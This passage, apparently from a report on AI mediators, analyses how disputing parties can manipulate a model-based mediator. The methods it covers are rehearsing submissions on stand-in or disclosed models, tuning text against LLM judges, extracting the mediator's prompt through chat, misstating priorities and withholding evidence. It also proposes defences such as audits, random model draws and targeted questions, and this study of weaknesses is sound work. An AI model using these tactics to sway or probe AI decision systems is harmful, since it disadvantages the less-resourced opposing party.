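Corrections also give a party another chance to influence the model. A comment such as "the summary understates how clearly the mortar caused the leak" is new advocacy that reaches the model after the original statement has been filtered. If the model revises the summary each time, the roofer can use comments to test what sways it, just as they can use reactions to proposals. A party whose own AI drafts ten polished objections will get more changes than one who types a single hesitant sentence. The revised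 summary then looks more trustworthy than the original statement because both sides supposedly approved it.

An operator can limit this without giving up the check. It could require each correction to cite a passage in the original submission that the summary omits or misstates, and use ordinary software to confirm that the passage exists. New arguments and evidence would go through the same filters as the first statement. Allowing only one or two rounds of corrections would leave parties little room to experiment, and the summary could quote the disputed passage instead of paraphrasing it again. Someone who struggles with written English should be able to make corrections by phone or in their own language.

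None of the experiments described here included corrections by the parties, so it is still unknown how much accuracy such corrections restore and how much slant they introduce. Researchers could measure both by planting known errors in summaries, half of them favorable to the party who checks, and recording which ones that party reports.

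## Whether to disclose the mediator's model and prompt

Keeping the mediator's model secret probably gives little protection against a submission tuned to persuade a model, because a statement that persuades one good model tends to persuade others. Secrecy also keeps the parties from learning which way the model is biased. Whether to disclose the prompt, the operator's written instructions to the model, is harder to decide, because a party who has both the model and the prompt can test submissions on a working copy of the mediator.

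### Why the parties would want to know

Two models given the same case can rule for different sides. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of Kleros, a platform that settles disputes with panels of human jurors. They gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same instructions and the same 99 real disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. ChatGPT ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude in 14. Claude's total was closer to that of the human jurors.

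When Kleros repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, 11 decisions changed, ten in the exchange's favor and one in the customer's. If the two versions had the same leaning, chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 1% of the time. Kleros has a commercial interest in showing that a single AI judge is unreliable, but it has published the data.

Opus 4.8 required more proof from the party bringing a claim than Opus 4.7 did. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and the exchange produced no evidence that the customer had authorized it. Opus 4.7 inferred fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that the exchange's defense was weak but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim. A customer who knew about this tendency could have looked for more evidence, which is a legitimate use of disclosure.

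Disclosure also makes the parties' consent more meaningful. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), which also calls for mandatory disclosure, warns that parties may challenge arbitration awards by arguing that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. Mediation produces no award to challenge, but a mediated settlement depends even more on consent, since nothing else binds the parties.

Someone who knows the model and prompt can also contest a mistake. A homeowner who doubts a $6,100 proposal could run the same file twenty times and find that the figure is usually near $5,000. Or the homeowner might find an instruction in the prompt to split the difference whenever evidence is missing, and argue that this is unfair.

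Finally, secrecy favors parties who use the mediator often. A roofing company that uses it forty times a year will learn how it reacts even if the operator publishes nothing, but a homeowner who uses it once will not.

### Rehearsal, and why a judge is not a cipher

The main argument against disclosure is that it makes rehearsal much more effective. In the earlier example, picking the best of 16 drafts gained the roofer about $160 with a loosely matched stand-in and about $530 with the mediator's own model, so disclosing the model and prompt could more than triple the gain. The prompt would also show how the operator labels the parties' documents, which would make the labels easier to imitate.

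Parties can use rehearsal to test more than their wording. Gandall and colleagues accept that if their AI arbitrator answered questions in advance, a party could query it "for hours" looking for a loophole in a contract. They expect companies to do this more than consumers, who are busy with their own lives.

Security engineers usually distrust secrecy about a system's design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Keeping only the key secret works because a key is random and easy to replace, and because with a good cipher, a wrong guess at the key doesn't reveal how close it was.

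A model's dispositions come from training, so an operator can't replace them as easily as a key. Every decision also reveals something about them, and because a slightly better draft tends to produce a slightly better figure, a party can improve a submission step by step. Some dispositions ought to be public anyway, such as how much weight the mediator gives to a conversation that nobody wrote down.

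Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the operator still shouldn't rely on the prompt staying secret. Models are poor at keeping information confidential, so a party who chats with the mediator may be able to extract the prompt unless separate software checks each reply.

### How people adapt to a published rule

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school selected students on that basis and parents found out, they could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

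In their model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and can change the facts Jury sees, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury tries to choose the rule whose decisions, after Contestant's changes, will most often be correct for people's original features.

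Suppose that only children from homes with more than 50 books will do well, that admission is worth $500 to every family, and that a book costs $10. If the school publishes a cutoff just above 50, almost every family will buy enough books to pass. If it publishes a cutoff of 100, only families that already own more than 50 will find the extra books worth buying, so the school admits the right students. But a family with 60 books now has to buy 40 that it doesn't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for what deserving applicants have to spend to be accepted.

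The solution fails when adapting is easier for some people than for others. If some families can get books for $5, a cutoff of 100 admits any of them that owns even one book. A cutoff of 150 would sort those families correctly, but it would reject families who pay $10 and own between 50 and 100. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) proved more generally that when adapting is always harder for one group, the best single rule wrongly rejects some of that group and wrongly accepts some of the other. Subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off, because the decision-maker changes the rule in response.

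Publishing the mediator's prompt would therefore not make the parties equal. The roofer and the homeowner would both have it, but the one with more time and better tools would benefit more from it.

Hiding the rule doesn't solve this, because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, it may leak, and outsiders can often work it out from past decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, analyzed what happens when people respond to a guess about a hidden rule. Suppose the school keeps its cutoff of 100 secret, and a family with 60 books guesses from its neighbors' results that the cutoff is 90. The family buys 30 books and is still rejected, although it would have bought 40 and been admitted if it had known the rule. The increase in the decision-maker's errors is what they call the price of opacity:

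*price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the real rule*

Secrecy can do a lot of harm even when people guess the hidden rule almost correctly. People change only as much as they think they need to, so many end up close to the cutoff, where a small mistake can change the outcome. In an experiment with loan data, secrecy could disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. Someone who uses a mediator only once is in much the same position.

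The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy sometimes reduces errors. Ghalme and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker designed the rule for people who know it, and whoever wrote an AI mediator's prompt probably didn't do that. Their result is a good reason not to assume that secrecy helps, but it doesn't prove that publishing the prompt would be better.

Vague disclosure has its own risks. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies people who receive only a noisy signal of the rule used to judge them. If they take the signal at face value, the gap in outcomes between groups can grow without limit as the noise increases, and the group that can adapt more easily may be hurt more. If they weigh the signal against their prior beliefs, the gap stays bounded. An operator that publishes vague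 hints about what its mediator looks for could mislead the people who trust those hints most.

These models fit a mediator only roughly. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most of the research assumes both sides know the rule and the cost of adapting to it. Jury can tell people apart because changing a submission has a cost, but rewording a statement with AI costs about a dollar. A supplier's invoice or a neighbor's photograph is harder to change, honestly or dishonestly. An operator can therefore disclose the model and prompt more safely if the mediator's proposals depend mostly on such evidence.

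### Tuning for one legal judge and facing another

Keeping the mediator's model secret protects the other party only if tuning arguments on a different model works badly. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (April 2026). They used two AI judges, the lenient Qwen3-32B and the strict DeepSeek-V3, to grade answers to Swiss law exams.

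The researchers tuned the instructions that told four other AI setups how to answer the questions. In each of six rounds, the answering model identified what had gone wrong in low-scoring answers and revised its instructions, and the software kept the best-scoring version. They then had both judges grade answers to 2,541 new questions. The table gives the gain over the original instructions, in points out of 100.

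| Answering model | Strict judge, tuned on strict | Strict judge, tuned on lenient | Lenient judge, tuned on lenient | Lenient judge, tuned on strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.4 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.0 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

Every set of instructions helped with the judge it wasn't tuned on, but those tuned on the lenient judge transferred better. For three of the four answering models, tuning on the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores more than tuning on the strict judge did. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's criticism led to narrow instructions tied to particular practice questions, while the lenient judge's led to general advice, such as setting out the issue, the law, the analysis and the conclusion. They appear to have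 tuned only once for each combination, so chance may explain some of the differences.

Unlike in a dispute, the researchers tuned instructions for writing exam answers, not a party's own submission, and no opponent argued the other side. Part of the gain also came from better answers. The researchers read ten of the most improved ones and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals. A mediator should respond to a better legal argument, so that part of the gain isn't manipulation.

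Even so, the result weakens the case for hiding the model's name to prevent rehearsal. A party who practices on any capable model will probably find wording and structure that sway other models too. Secrecy helps more against strings of odd words tuned to one model, which transferred poorly in the experiments by Li, Xu and colleagues. But a reader would notice those strings anyway.

Both judges used the same grading prompt, so the study doesn't show how much a secret prompt would help. For now, a reasonable compromise is to disclose which model and version the mediator uses, explain its standards in plain language, and withhold the prompt's exact wording. The homeowner would learn that the mediator gives little weight to undocumented conversations, but the roofer would still have to guess part of the prompt to build a working copy of the mediator.

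### What AI arbitration services disclose

The American Arbitration Association's rules require the human arbitrator to disclose anything that might raise reasonable doubts about impartiality. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association replaces the arbitrator. The rules contain no similar procedure for the AI, although it makes the preliminary decision and selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. They also do not require the association to name the model, its version or its prompt.

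The American Arbitration Association says somewhat more elsewhere. Its *AI Governance at the AAA* lists principles that include communicating clearly the choices it makes in developing AI. In the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, its technology chief, Diana Didia, explains that the system uses carefully engineered prompts and models restricted to defined collections of material. She also warns that systems need to be validated again when the underlying model changes, and that many organizations can't see which models their tools run on. But the association's *Release Notes* for July 2026, which cover details as small as the length of file names, do not identify a model or report a change to one.

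The American Arbitration Association (2026) sells a tool for rehearsing a case, the Resolution Simulator, which it advertises as using the AI Arbitrator's own reasoning. One party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, corrects the AI's summaries, and receives an issue-by-issue analysis and a simulated decision. The association recommends the tool for "testing strategies" and says a party can use it before, during or outside an arbitration. Its product page doesn't mention any limit on the number of simulations or any notice to the other side.

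A party who buys a simulation can therefore study something close to the issue analysis that the association withholds from both parties in a real case. The opponent may not know that the simulation took place. The association is aware of the general problem. In slides for a February 2026 meeting, AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), Didia notes that parties already use AI to simulate outcomes and warns of an asymmetry if only arbitrators face restrictions.

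Gandall and colleagues, who built the Arbitrus service, are no more open about its models. They decline to name a specific language model because the best choice may change and the system uses several. In the design they described in 2025, a group of statistical classifiers first votes on who should win, and a language model then writes an explanation. Disclosing the language model and its prompt would therefore reveal little about how such a system decides.

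US law may not settle the matter soon. Bloomberg Government reports that practitioners and scholars expect new disputes over what the 1925 Federal Arbitration Act requires arbitrators to disclose about AI.

### Between secrecy and full disclosure

An operator could give the model and prompt to an independent auditor rather than to the parties. The auditor would measure the manipulation effect, check whether the mediator favors companies or consumers, and publish the results without the prompt. This protects against rehearsal, and the results would be more useful to a homeowner than the prompt itself. It works only if the auditor is independent, and the oversight that the American Arbitration Association describes is done by the association itself. The auditor would also have to repeat the tests after every model update, because the change from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 moved a tenth of the decisions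 in the Kleros sample toward the exchange.

The operator could also disclose everything after the case. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would be interested to know whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. By then it is too late to use the prompt to rehearse for the same dispute, but a party could use it to rehearse for the next one if the operator keeps the same prompt. Companies with many disputes would collect the most prompts. Disclosure after the case helps the homeowner only if there is still time to act, so an operator could let either party withdraw from a mediated settlement within a week of disclosure.

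Random choice comes closest to giving the mediator a secret key. The operator publishes a list of models and draws one after both parties have filed. Suppose there are five models, and the correlation between any two models' responses to the roofer's drafts is 0.3. If the roofer picks the best of 16 drafts using only one of the models, the expected gain falls from $530 to about $230. But the roofer can test every draft on all five and choose the one with the best average:

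*expected gain = c × s × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)*

*k* is the number of models and *ρ* is the correlation between their responses. As before, *c* depends on the number of drafts, and *s* is the spread in one model's responses, which is $300 in this example. With five models the gain is about $350. Even with a very long list of models, it would not fall below about $290, because their responses are correlated.

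A random draw also makes the result partly a matter of luck. A customer in the Kleros test would have had a much better chance with Claude Opus 4.7 than with ChatGPT 5.5. Averaging the proposals of all five models would limit the roofer's expected gain just as well without relying on luck, though it would cost more to run. Randomness may have other benefits. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) examines whether randomized rules can reduce the unequal errors that arise when some groups adapt more easily than others.

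The operator could also let both sides test their submissions on the real mediator a limited number of times. In the running example, the roofer could expect to gain about $250 by testing five drafts once each, compared with $750 for the best of 100 drafts scored exactly. The homeowner would get the same five tests at no extra charge. If the model and prompt are public, the roofer can easily get around the limit by running as many tests as they like elsewhere. Even if the prompt is secret, the roofer can use another model to narrow a hundred drafts down to five before using the tests. Still, equal and limited access would be fairer than a simulator that only one side has bought.

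### Choosing a model as parties choose an arbitrator

The parties could also choose the model together. Ast, George and Dean argue in Wolters Kluwer that this would resemble choosing an arbitrator. Parties to commercial arbitration spend a lot of time and money on that choice because different arbitrators can reach different results on the same facts. Likewise, a company that knows a certain model version tends to favor it has reason to name that version in its contracts, and consumer groups have reason to object. The three suggest adapting arbitration's existing safeguards: lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, a procedure for challenging a model, and panels instead of a single decision-maker. They compare large panels to the juries of ancient Athens, which were hard to manipulate because the city drew hundreds of jurors by lot.

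Choosing a model is much like choosing a human arbitrator, except that a party can test a model on the actual dispute in minutes before agreeing to use it. Suppose five approved models would propose payments of $4,100, $4,400, $4,700, $5,000 and $5,600 in the roofing dispute, and each side may strike two from the list. If both sides have tested the models, the roofer strikes the two lowest and the homeowner the two highest, which leaves $4,700. If only the roofer has tested them and the homeowner strikes two of the remaining three at random, the expected proposal rises to $5,100, because the right to strike models is worth much less to a party who doesn't know what they would propose.

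Many consumers would have no real choice of model. Gandall and colleagues concede that big companies don't bargain with individual customers, so the company would choose any model named in its standard terms. A named version may also become unavailable when its developer replaces it. A clause that allows updates could give the parties a mediator with different biases from the one they agreed to.

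Where the parties can bargain, they could agree on a list of models when they sign the contract, before either knows which bias would help it. The operator would draw a model from that list only after both sides had filed their submissions. The roofer could still rehearse a statement on every listed model, but could no longer pick the one that responded most favorably to it.

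## Misreported interests and one-sided accounts of the facts

A party can mislead a mediator by misstating what it wants, or by telling the truth but leaving out the facts that hurt its case. Neither tactic requires hidden text, rehearsal or forged documents. When a mediator trades one issue for another, a party can win a real concession by lying about its priorities. Economists have proved that, under fairly general conditions, no mediator can give parties enough incentive to be honest without losing some worthwhile deals. Leaving out evidence benefits a party when the mediator can't tell whether the evidence exists. Researchers have hardly tested how AI mediators respond to either tactic.

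### Pretending to want an apology

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a mediation experiment based on a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong one, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the jersey cost $90 and three issues remain: the refund, an apology from the seller, and removal of the seller's review. The mediator asks each side to divide 100 points among these issues. The seller gives each issue points according to how much they want to avoid conceding it.

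| Issue | Buyer's real priorities | Buyer's false priorities | Seller's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 50 | 41 | 40 |
| Apology | 10 | 41 | 50 |
| Removal of the review | 40 | 18 | 10 |

The mediator could settle this with Adjusted Winner, a procedure proposed by Brams and Taylor that people have used in divorces. As *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes it, each issue first goes to the side that put more points on it. The side with the higher total then gives some of what it won to the other side, starting with the issue on which the ratio of their points is closest to even, until the totals are equal.

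If the buyer is honest, they win the refund and the removal of the review, together worth 90 points, while the seller avoids the apology, worth 50. To even this out, the buyer gives back four-ninths of the refund. The buyer gets $50, the seller removes the review without apologizing, and each side ends up with about 68 points.

Now suppose the buyer claims to want the apology as much as the refund. The buyer wins the same two issues, but they seem to be worth only 59 points, so the buyer gives back a ninth of the refund and keeps $80. On the mediator's figures, each side has about 54 points, so the deal looks fair. By the buyer's real priorities, it is worth 84 points to them, and they have gained $30 by giving up an apology they hardly wanted.

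To gain by misreporting, the buyer has to know roughly what the seller wants. A buyer who exaggerates too much, putting 60 points on the apology, 25 on the refund and 15 on the review, will lose the whole refund and get most of an apology. That result is worth about 47 points by the buyer's real priorities, compared with 68 for reporting honestly.

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out the best way to misreport interests when bargaining without a mediator. If a negotiator knows how the other side ranks the issues, and each issue comes in the same number of units, the best lie is to claim the same ranking, which they call the "fixed-pie lie". It is easy to believe because people tend to assume that the other side's interests are the opposite of their own. Across all 14,400 possible pairs of rankings of five issues, the lie never hurt the liar. When the issues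 could be divided freely, it helped in every case except those where the two sides actually had the same ranking. In an experiment, people were also more satisfied with a deal from a lying computer program than with the same deal from an honest one.

Aziz and colleagues show that under Adjusted Winner, an honest party always gets at least half the total value, measured by its own points, whatever the other side reports. They also find a near-equilibrium in which one side tells the truth and the other copies its points with tiny changes. Neither side could gain more than a trivial amount by reporting something else, and the liar takes nearly all of the benefit from trading issues.

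A language model that uses its own judgment to trade issues offers no such guarantee. An operator could restore the guarantee by having the model ask about priorities and ordinary software calculate the trade. But a procedure that counts only points leaves out what people deserve. If the seller plainly sent the wrong jersey, for example, the buyer may be entitled to all $90, however the two sides assigned their points.

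### What the September 2026 experiment tested

Hale and Gratch's September 2026 study is the closest experiment to this situation. They recruited 164 people to play the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, another recruit mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated from one to ten whether the AI mediator should step in. If the rating was above seven, GPT-5 wrote a message to the parties.

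Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the two reviews and apologies. The human and AI mediators could see both sides' points. Participants earned $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $3.00, depending on how far the deal met their stated priorities. They got no bonus if either side walked away.

The AI suggested trades at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell after the AI spoke, from an average of 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not fall significantly after a human mediator spoke. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, the AI seemed to help them find a deal worth more in total, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). About 47% of disputes with the AI ended without a deal, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no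 mediator, but chance could easily explain those differences.

The experiment does not show how much a seller could gain by lying about priorities. Hale and Gratch tied the bonus to stated priorities to encourage people to stick to them. That was sensible in a study of whether mediators help people find good trades, but it left no separate record of what each seller really wanted. If the points a seller typed in also determined the bonus, a calculating seller should have claimed to want whatever was easiest to get. When sellers restated their priorities afterward, their answers matched the originals only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. The sellers may have changed their minds, answered carelessly or misreported, and the data can't show which.

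The results give some reason for concern, because a mediator that proposes trades at every turn gives a party more chances to gain something in return for a false concession. Receiving an apology was the lowest priority for both the AI buyer, at 13 points, and the average seller, at about 15, so either could have pretended to want one and then given it up with little loss.

A direct test would assign each participant private values, pay them according to those values, and let them tell the mediator anything they liked. Some participants could receive advice on how to misstate their priorities. Comparing their results with those of honest participants would show the effect of manipulation.

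### Why lying about value pays

A party can misreport its priorities or the worst deal it would accept. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example of the second. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner, and either $20 or $100 to a possible buyer. Each person's two values are equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them.

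Suppose the object is worth nothing to the seller. If the seller admits this and the buyer is honest, the price will be $10 or $50, for an average gain of $30. If the seller claims it is worth $80, half the time there will be no sale, but the other half the price will be $90. The average gain is then $45, so the seller does better by lying, even though it prevents half the sales.

The mediator can remove this temptation by sometimes declining to recommend a good deal. In Myerson's improved plan, if one side reports being eager to trade and the other reports being reluctant, the mediator recommends a sale only five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant side with no gain. An eager seller then expects $33.33 whether they lie or tell the truth. The drawback is that one time in twelve, two people who could both have gained reach no deal. The parties would also have to accept the refusal,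 even though they could ignore the mediator and keep bargaining.

This plan works only if the parties report to the mediator separately. If an eager seller knew that the buyer was eager too, the seller would get $50 by being honest and about $67 by lying. So private intake chats, which let false claims go unchallenged, also help keep people honest about how badly they want a deal. A mediator that reveals one side's position through its revised proposals weakens this incentive to be honest.

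### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the problem goes well beyond this example. They considered one seller and one buyer bargaining over a single object, and asked whether any procedure could meet four requirements at once:

- Each side does best by being honest if the other side is honest.
- Each side expects to gain at least nothing, whatever its own value, so it is willing to take part.
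- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and never otherwise.
- Nobody outside the bargain adds money.

No procedure can do this when the following conditions hold. The two values are independent, and each is known only to the person who holds it. Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap. Both sides are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.

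The theorem can fail without the condition about continuous ranges. If the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, each with equal probability, a mediator can offer a fixed price of $2. Both accept exactly when a sale would benefit both, and neither has any reason to lie. The theorem applies again once there is even a small chance of values throughout the ranges.

The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains the problem for a buyer and a seller whose values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. To make both of them honest while achieving every worthwhile sale, the procedure has to give each of them the whole gain from trade on average, which adds up to twice as much as the bargain creates.

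Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple rule in which both sides submit sealed prices. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average. Let *c* be the object's value to the seller and *v* its value to the buyer. When each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, these two strategies are the best responses to each other:

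*seller's price = ⅔c + ¼*

*buyer's price = ⅔v + 1/12*

The seller usually asks for more than *c*, and the buyer usually offers less than *v*. Setting the two prices equal shows that they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least ¼. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) explains why they exaggerate. A seller who asks for slightly more than the object is worth to them loses only sales that would have brought almost no profit, and gets a higher price on all the others.

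To find what this costs, let *x* be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. Its probability density is 1 − *x*, so:

*possible gains = ∫ x(1 − x) dx from 0 to 1 = 1/6*

*gains achieved = ∫ x(1 − x) dx from ¼ to 1 = 9/64*

The parties achieve about 84% of the possible gains. The 44% of worthwhile deals they miss are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure does better on average in this example without outside money.

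The roofing dispute can take the same form. Suppose the least the roofer would accept and the most the homeowner would pay are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $9,400. If the roofer would take $4,000 and the homeowner would pay $6,000, both would be better off settling at $5,000. But under these strategies, the roofer asks for about $5,017 and the homeowner offers about $4,783, so they fail to settle.

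### Why a cleverer mediator does not escape

An AI mediator can't get around the theorem by asking dozens of questions, comparing the answers and making a long series of trial proposals. This follows from the revelation principle. Suppose each party has found the best way to handle such an elaborate mediator, lies included. A simple mediator could ask both parties for their real values, work out what each would have told the elaborate one, and recommend the same result. Neither party would gain by lying to the simple mediator, because it already uses their best strategy for them. The theorem limits what the simple mediator can achieve, so it also limits the elaborate one, which produces the same outcomes.

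The argument assumes that the mediator knows the parties' values only through what they choose to report. A model could do better if it found a message in which the homeowner told a friend they would pay $7,000. But people would soon stop giving such a mediator access to their messages.

Real disputes also depart from the theorem's conditions. The two sides' limits are probably not independent, since both depend on who would win in court. A roofer and a homeowner who have both seen rotten mortar will each expect a higher payment. Economists have designed procedures that use such a link to reward honesty, but these procedures rely on something like side bets on what the other party will report, which few homeowners would accept. Risk aversion may help more. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that fully efficient deals become possible if the parties are risk-averse enough,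 as a roofer who can't make payroll may well be.

An operator could also pay the parties to settle, but in the example with values between 0 and 1 it would need to spend 1/6 on average, as much as the whole possible gain from trade.

In some settings a mediator can't get any useful information. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies competing firms that report privately to a mediator and then set their own prices. If the firms' secrets concern their costs, no scheme gets them to reveal anything that changes the outcome. If the secrets concern demand for their products, a mediator can sometimes succeed by rewarding an unfavorable admission with information about the other firms. Litigants aren't firms setting prices, but a mediator might similarly promise a party that admits a weakness a frank assessment of the other side's position. This would sacrifice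 some of the other side's confidentiality.

The theorem doesn't show who gains from lying. In the sealed-price example, both sides exaggerate equally, and both lose deals as a result. The mediator becomes unfair when one side exaggerates skillfully and the other answers honestly, as a homeowner might if the mediator's friendly questions made honesty feel safe.

### When silence gives a party away

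Lies about what a party wants are hard to disprove, but a party can often support claims about facts with evidence. Suppose the roofer photographed the flashing beside the chimney with a tape measure before covering it, and only the roofer has the photograph. The roofer will send the photograph to the mediator if the metal is long enough, but may leave it out if the metal is too short, without saying anything false.

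In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why withholding evidence should fail against a skeptical judge. Suppose the judge knows the photograph exists. A roofer with the best possible photograph will show it, so silence means the photograph is worse than that. A roofer with the next-best photograph then has reason to show it too, to avoid being taken for someone with a worse one. The same reasoning applies at each step down, until only a roofer with the worst photograph has nothing to gain by showing it, so the judge can treat silence as an admission that the photograph is the worst possible.

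For this to work, the judge must know that the party has the evidence and which way the party wants the decision to go. The evidence must also be easy to show and hard to fake.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed what happens when the judge isn't sure whether the party has any evidence. The roofer may simply never have taken a photograph. Silence is then ambiguous, and a roofer with a bad photograph can hide among those who have none. Suppose the mediator would propose anything from $0 to $9,400 depending on the photograph, with every figure equally likely, and that roofers without one have equally good cases on average. If *p* is the probability that the roofer has a photograph, a roofer facing a skeptical mediator will hide this share of the worst ones:

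*share hidden = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))*

If three-quarters of roofers take such photographs, the third of them whose photographs are least favorable to them will hide them. When a roofer shows no photograph, a correctly skeptical mediator proposes about $3,133, a third of the bill. A roofer whose photograph justifies only $1,000 therefore gains more than $2,000 by hiding it. An honest roofer who never took one has a case worth $4,700 on average, and so loses about $1,570. Even if 99% of roofers had a photograph, the 9% of them with the least favorable ones would still hide them.

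A mediator that drew no conclusion from silence would propose $4,700, and a roofer would hide any photograph that supported a lower figure. This is fair to honest roofers who have no photographs, but it gives those who hide evidence more than they would get by showing it. The right amount of suspicion depends on how often people in that position keep such records. A bank or a crypto exchange almost certainly logs its transactions, while a homeowner may not have photographed the ceiling.

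By that standard, Claude Opus 4.7 handled the disputed card charge in the Kleros test better than Opus 4.8 did, because it counted the missing record against the exchange, much as Grossman and Milgrom would recommend.

### True statements that mislead

A party can also mislead by choosing which true things to say. The roofer might write, "The roof stayed dry for three weeks after I finished." If it didn't rain in those three weeks, the sentence is true but isn't evidence that the flashing works. Removing emotional language or checking each claim for accuracy wouldn't expose the omission, so the mediator has to think to ask whether it rained.

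The best measurements of how such framing affects models still come from AI peer review, where Li, Wang and colleagues found that stressing favorable comparisons raised scores slightly. In mediation, an opposing account could weaken the effect, but after a private intake chat the mediator may have only one party's account of a particular fact.

### Whether models ask for what is missing

On average, Hale and Gratch's AI mediator asked the parties to support their claims, and asked for clarification, more often than the human mediators did. This is encouraging, but the humans were untrained crowd workers, and a language model classified the messages. Asking someone to support a claim is also easier than asking about a fact that nobody has mentioned, and the researchers didn't include a damaging fact that the mediator could have uncovered with a good question.

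Other research on models in dispute resolution mostly starts from a fuller record than a mediator would have. Chen and colleagues gave their simulated mediator an average of nearly five established facts per dispute, so the parties could not withhold them. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested models as assistants to a human judge in car insurance and domain name disputes. A model first wrote a structured summary of each dispute, covering the agreed facts, the points of disagreement, and both sides' demands and arguments. In separate prompts, the researchers then asked models which party was stronger and whether each argument was convincing.

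In one of their cases, an Indian insurer refused to pay for a stolen truck, arguing that the theft took place on December 18, 2002, the day before the owner bought the policy. The owner said it happened on December 23. According to the summary, the insurer admitted that its employee hadn't properly inspected the vehicle, and a court had accepted a police report supporting the owner. The owner won. A mediator given only the insurer's account, without the admission or the police report, could easily have concluded that the owner's claim was fraudulent.

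Researchers could use cases like this to test how a mediator handles omissions. They would remove one damaging fact from the submission of the party that knows it, keep the rest of the file fixed, and measure how much the mediator's proposal changes. They would also record whether the mediator asks a question that would bring the fact out. Some files should have nothing missing, because a model that always asks for more documents would otherwise seem to be detecting omissions. The party should also be free to answer evasively, since a good question helps only if the mediator notices when it hasn't been answered.

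### Making omissions harder

A mediator can reduce Dye's problem by asking about specific evidence. "Did you photograph the flashing before you covered it?" is harder for the roofer to evade than "Do you have anything to add?" The roofer must produce the photograph, refuse, or tell a lie that might be discovered later. The operator can prepare such questions for common kinds of dispute and ask both sides to list their records before either knows which ones will matter. The homeowner could also catch some omissions if they see the roofer's account. But pressing for documents gives a dishonest party more reason to forge one.

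False priorities call for a different kind of question. The buyer who put 41 points on both the refund and the apology should be equally happy with either, so the mediator could ask whether the buyer would take the apology and drop the refund. A buyer who refuses at once has probably exaggerated the apology's value, while one who bluffs and says yes risks getting only the apology.

An operator can also treat the two kinds of information differently. Priorities and lowest acceptable payments should stay private, because a party that learns the other side is eager to settle has more reason to lie. Factual claims and evidence should go to both sides unless there is a good reason for secrecy. In the roofing dispute, the roofer could tell the mediator in confidence that they need money by Friday, but the homeowner would see the claim that the roof stayed dry for three weeks. The homeowner would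 probably remember that it hadn't rained during that time, which would explain why the roof stayed dry.

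## Appeals to emotion, morality and vulnerability

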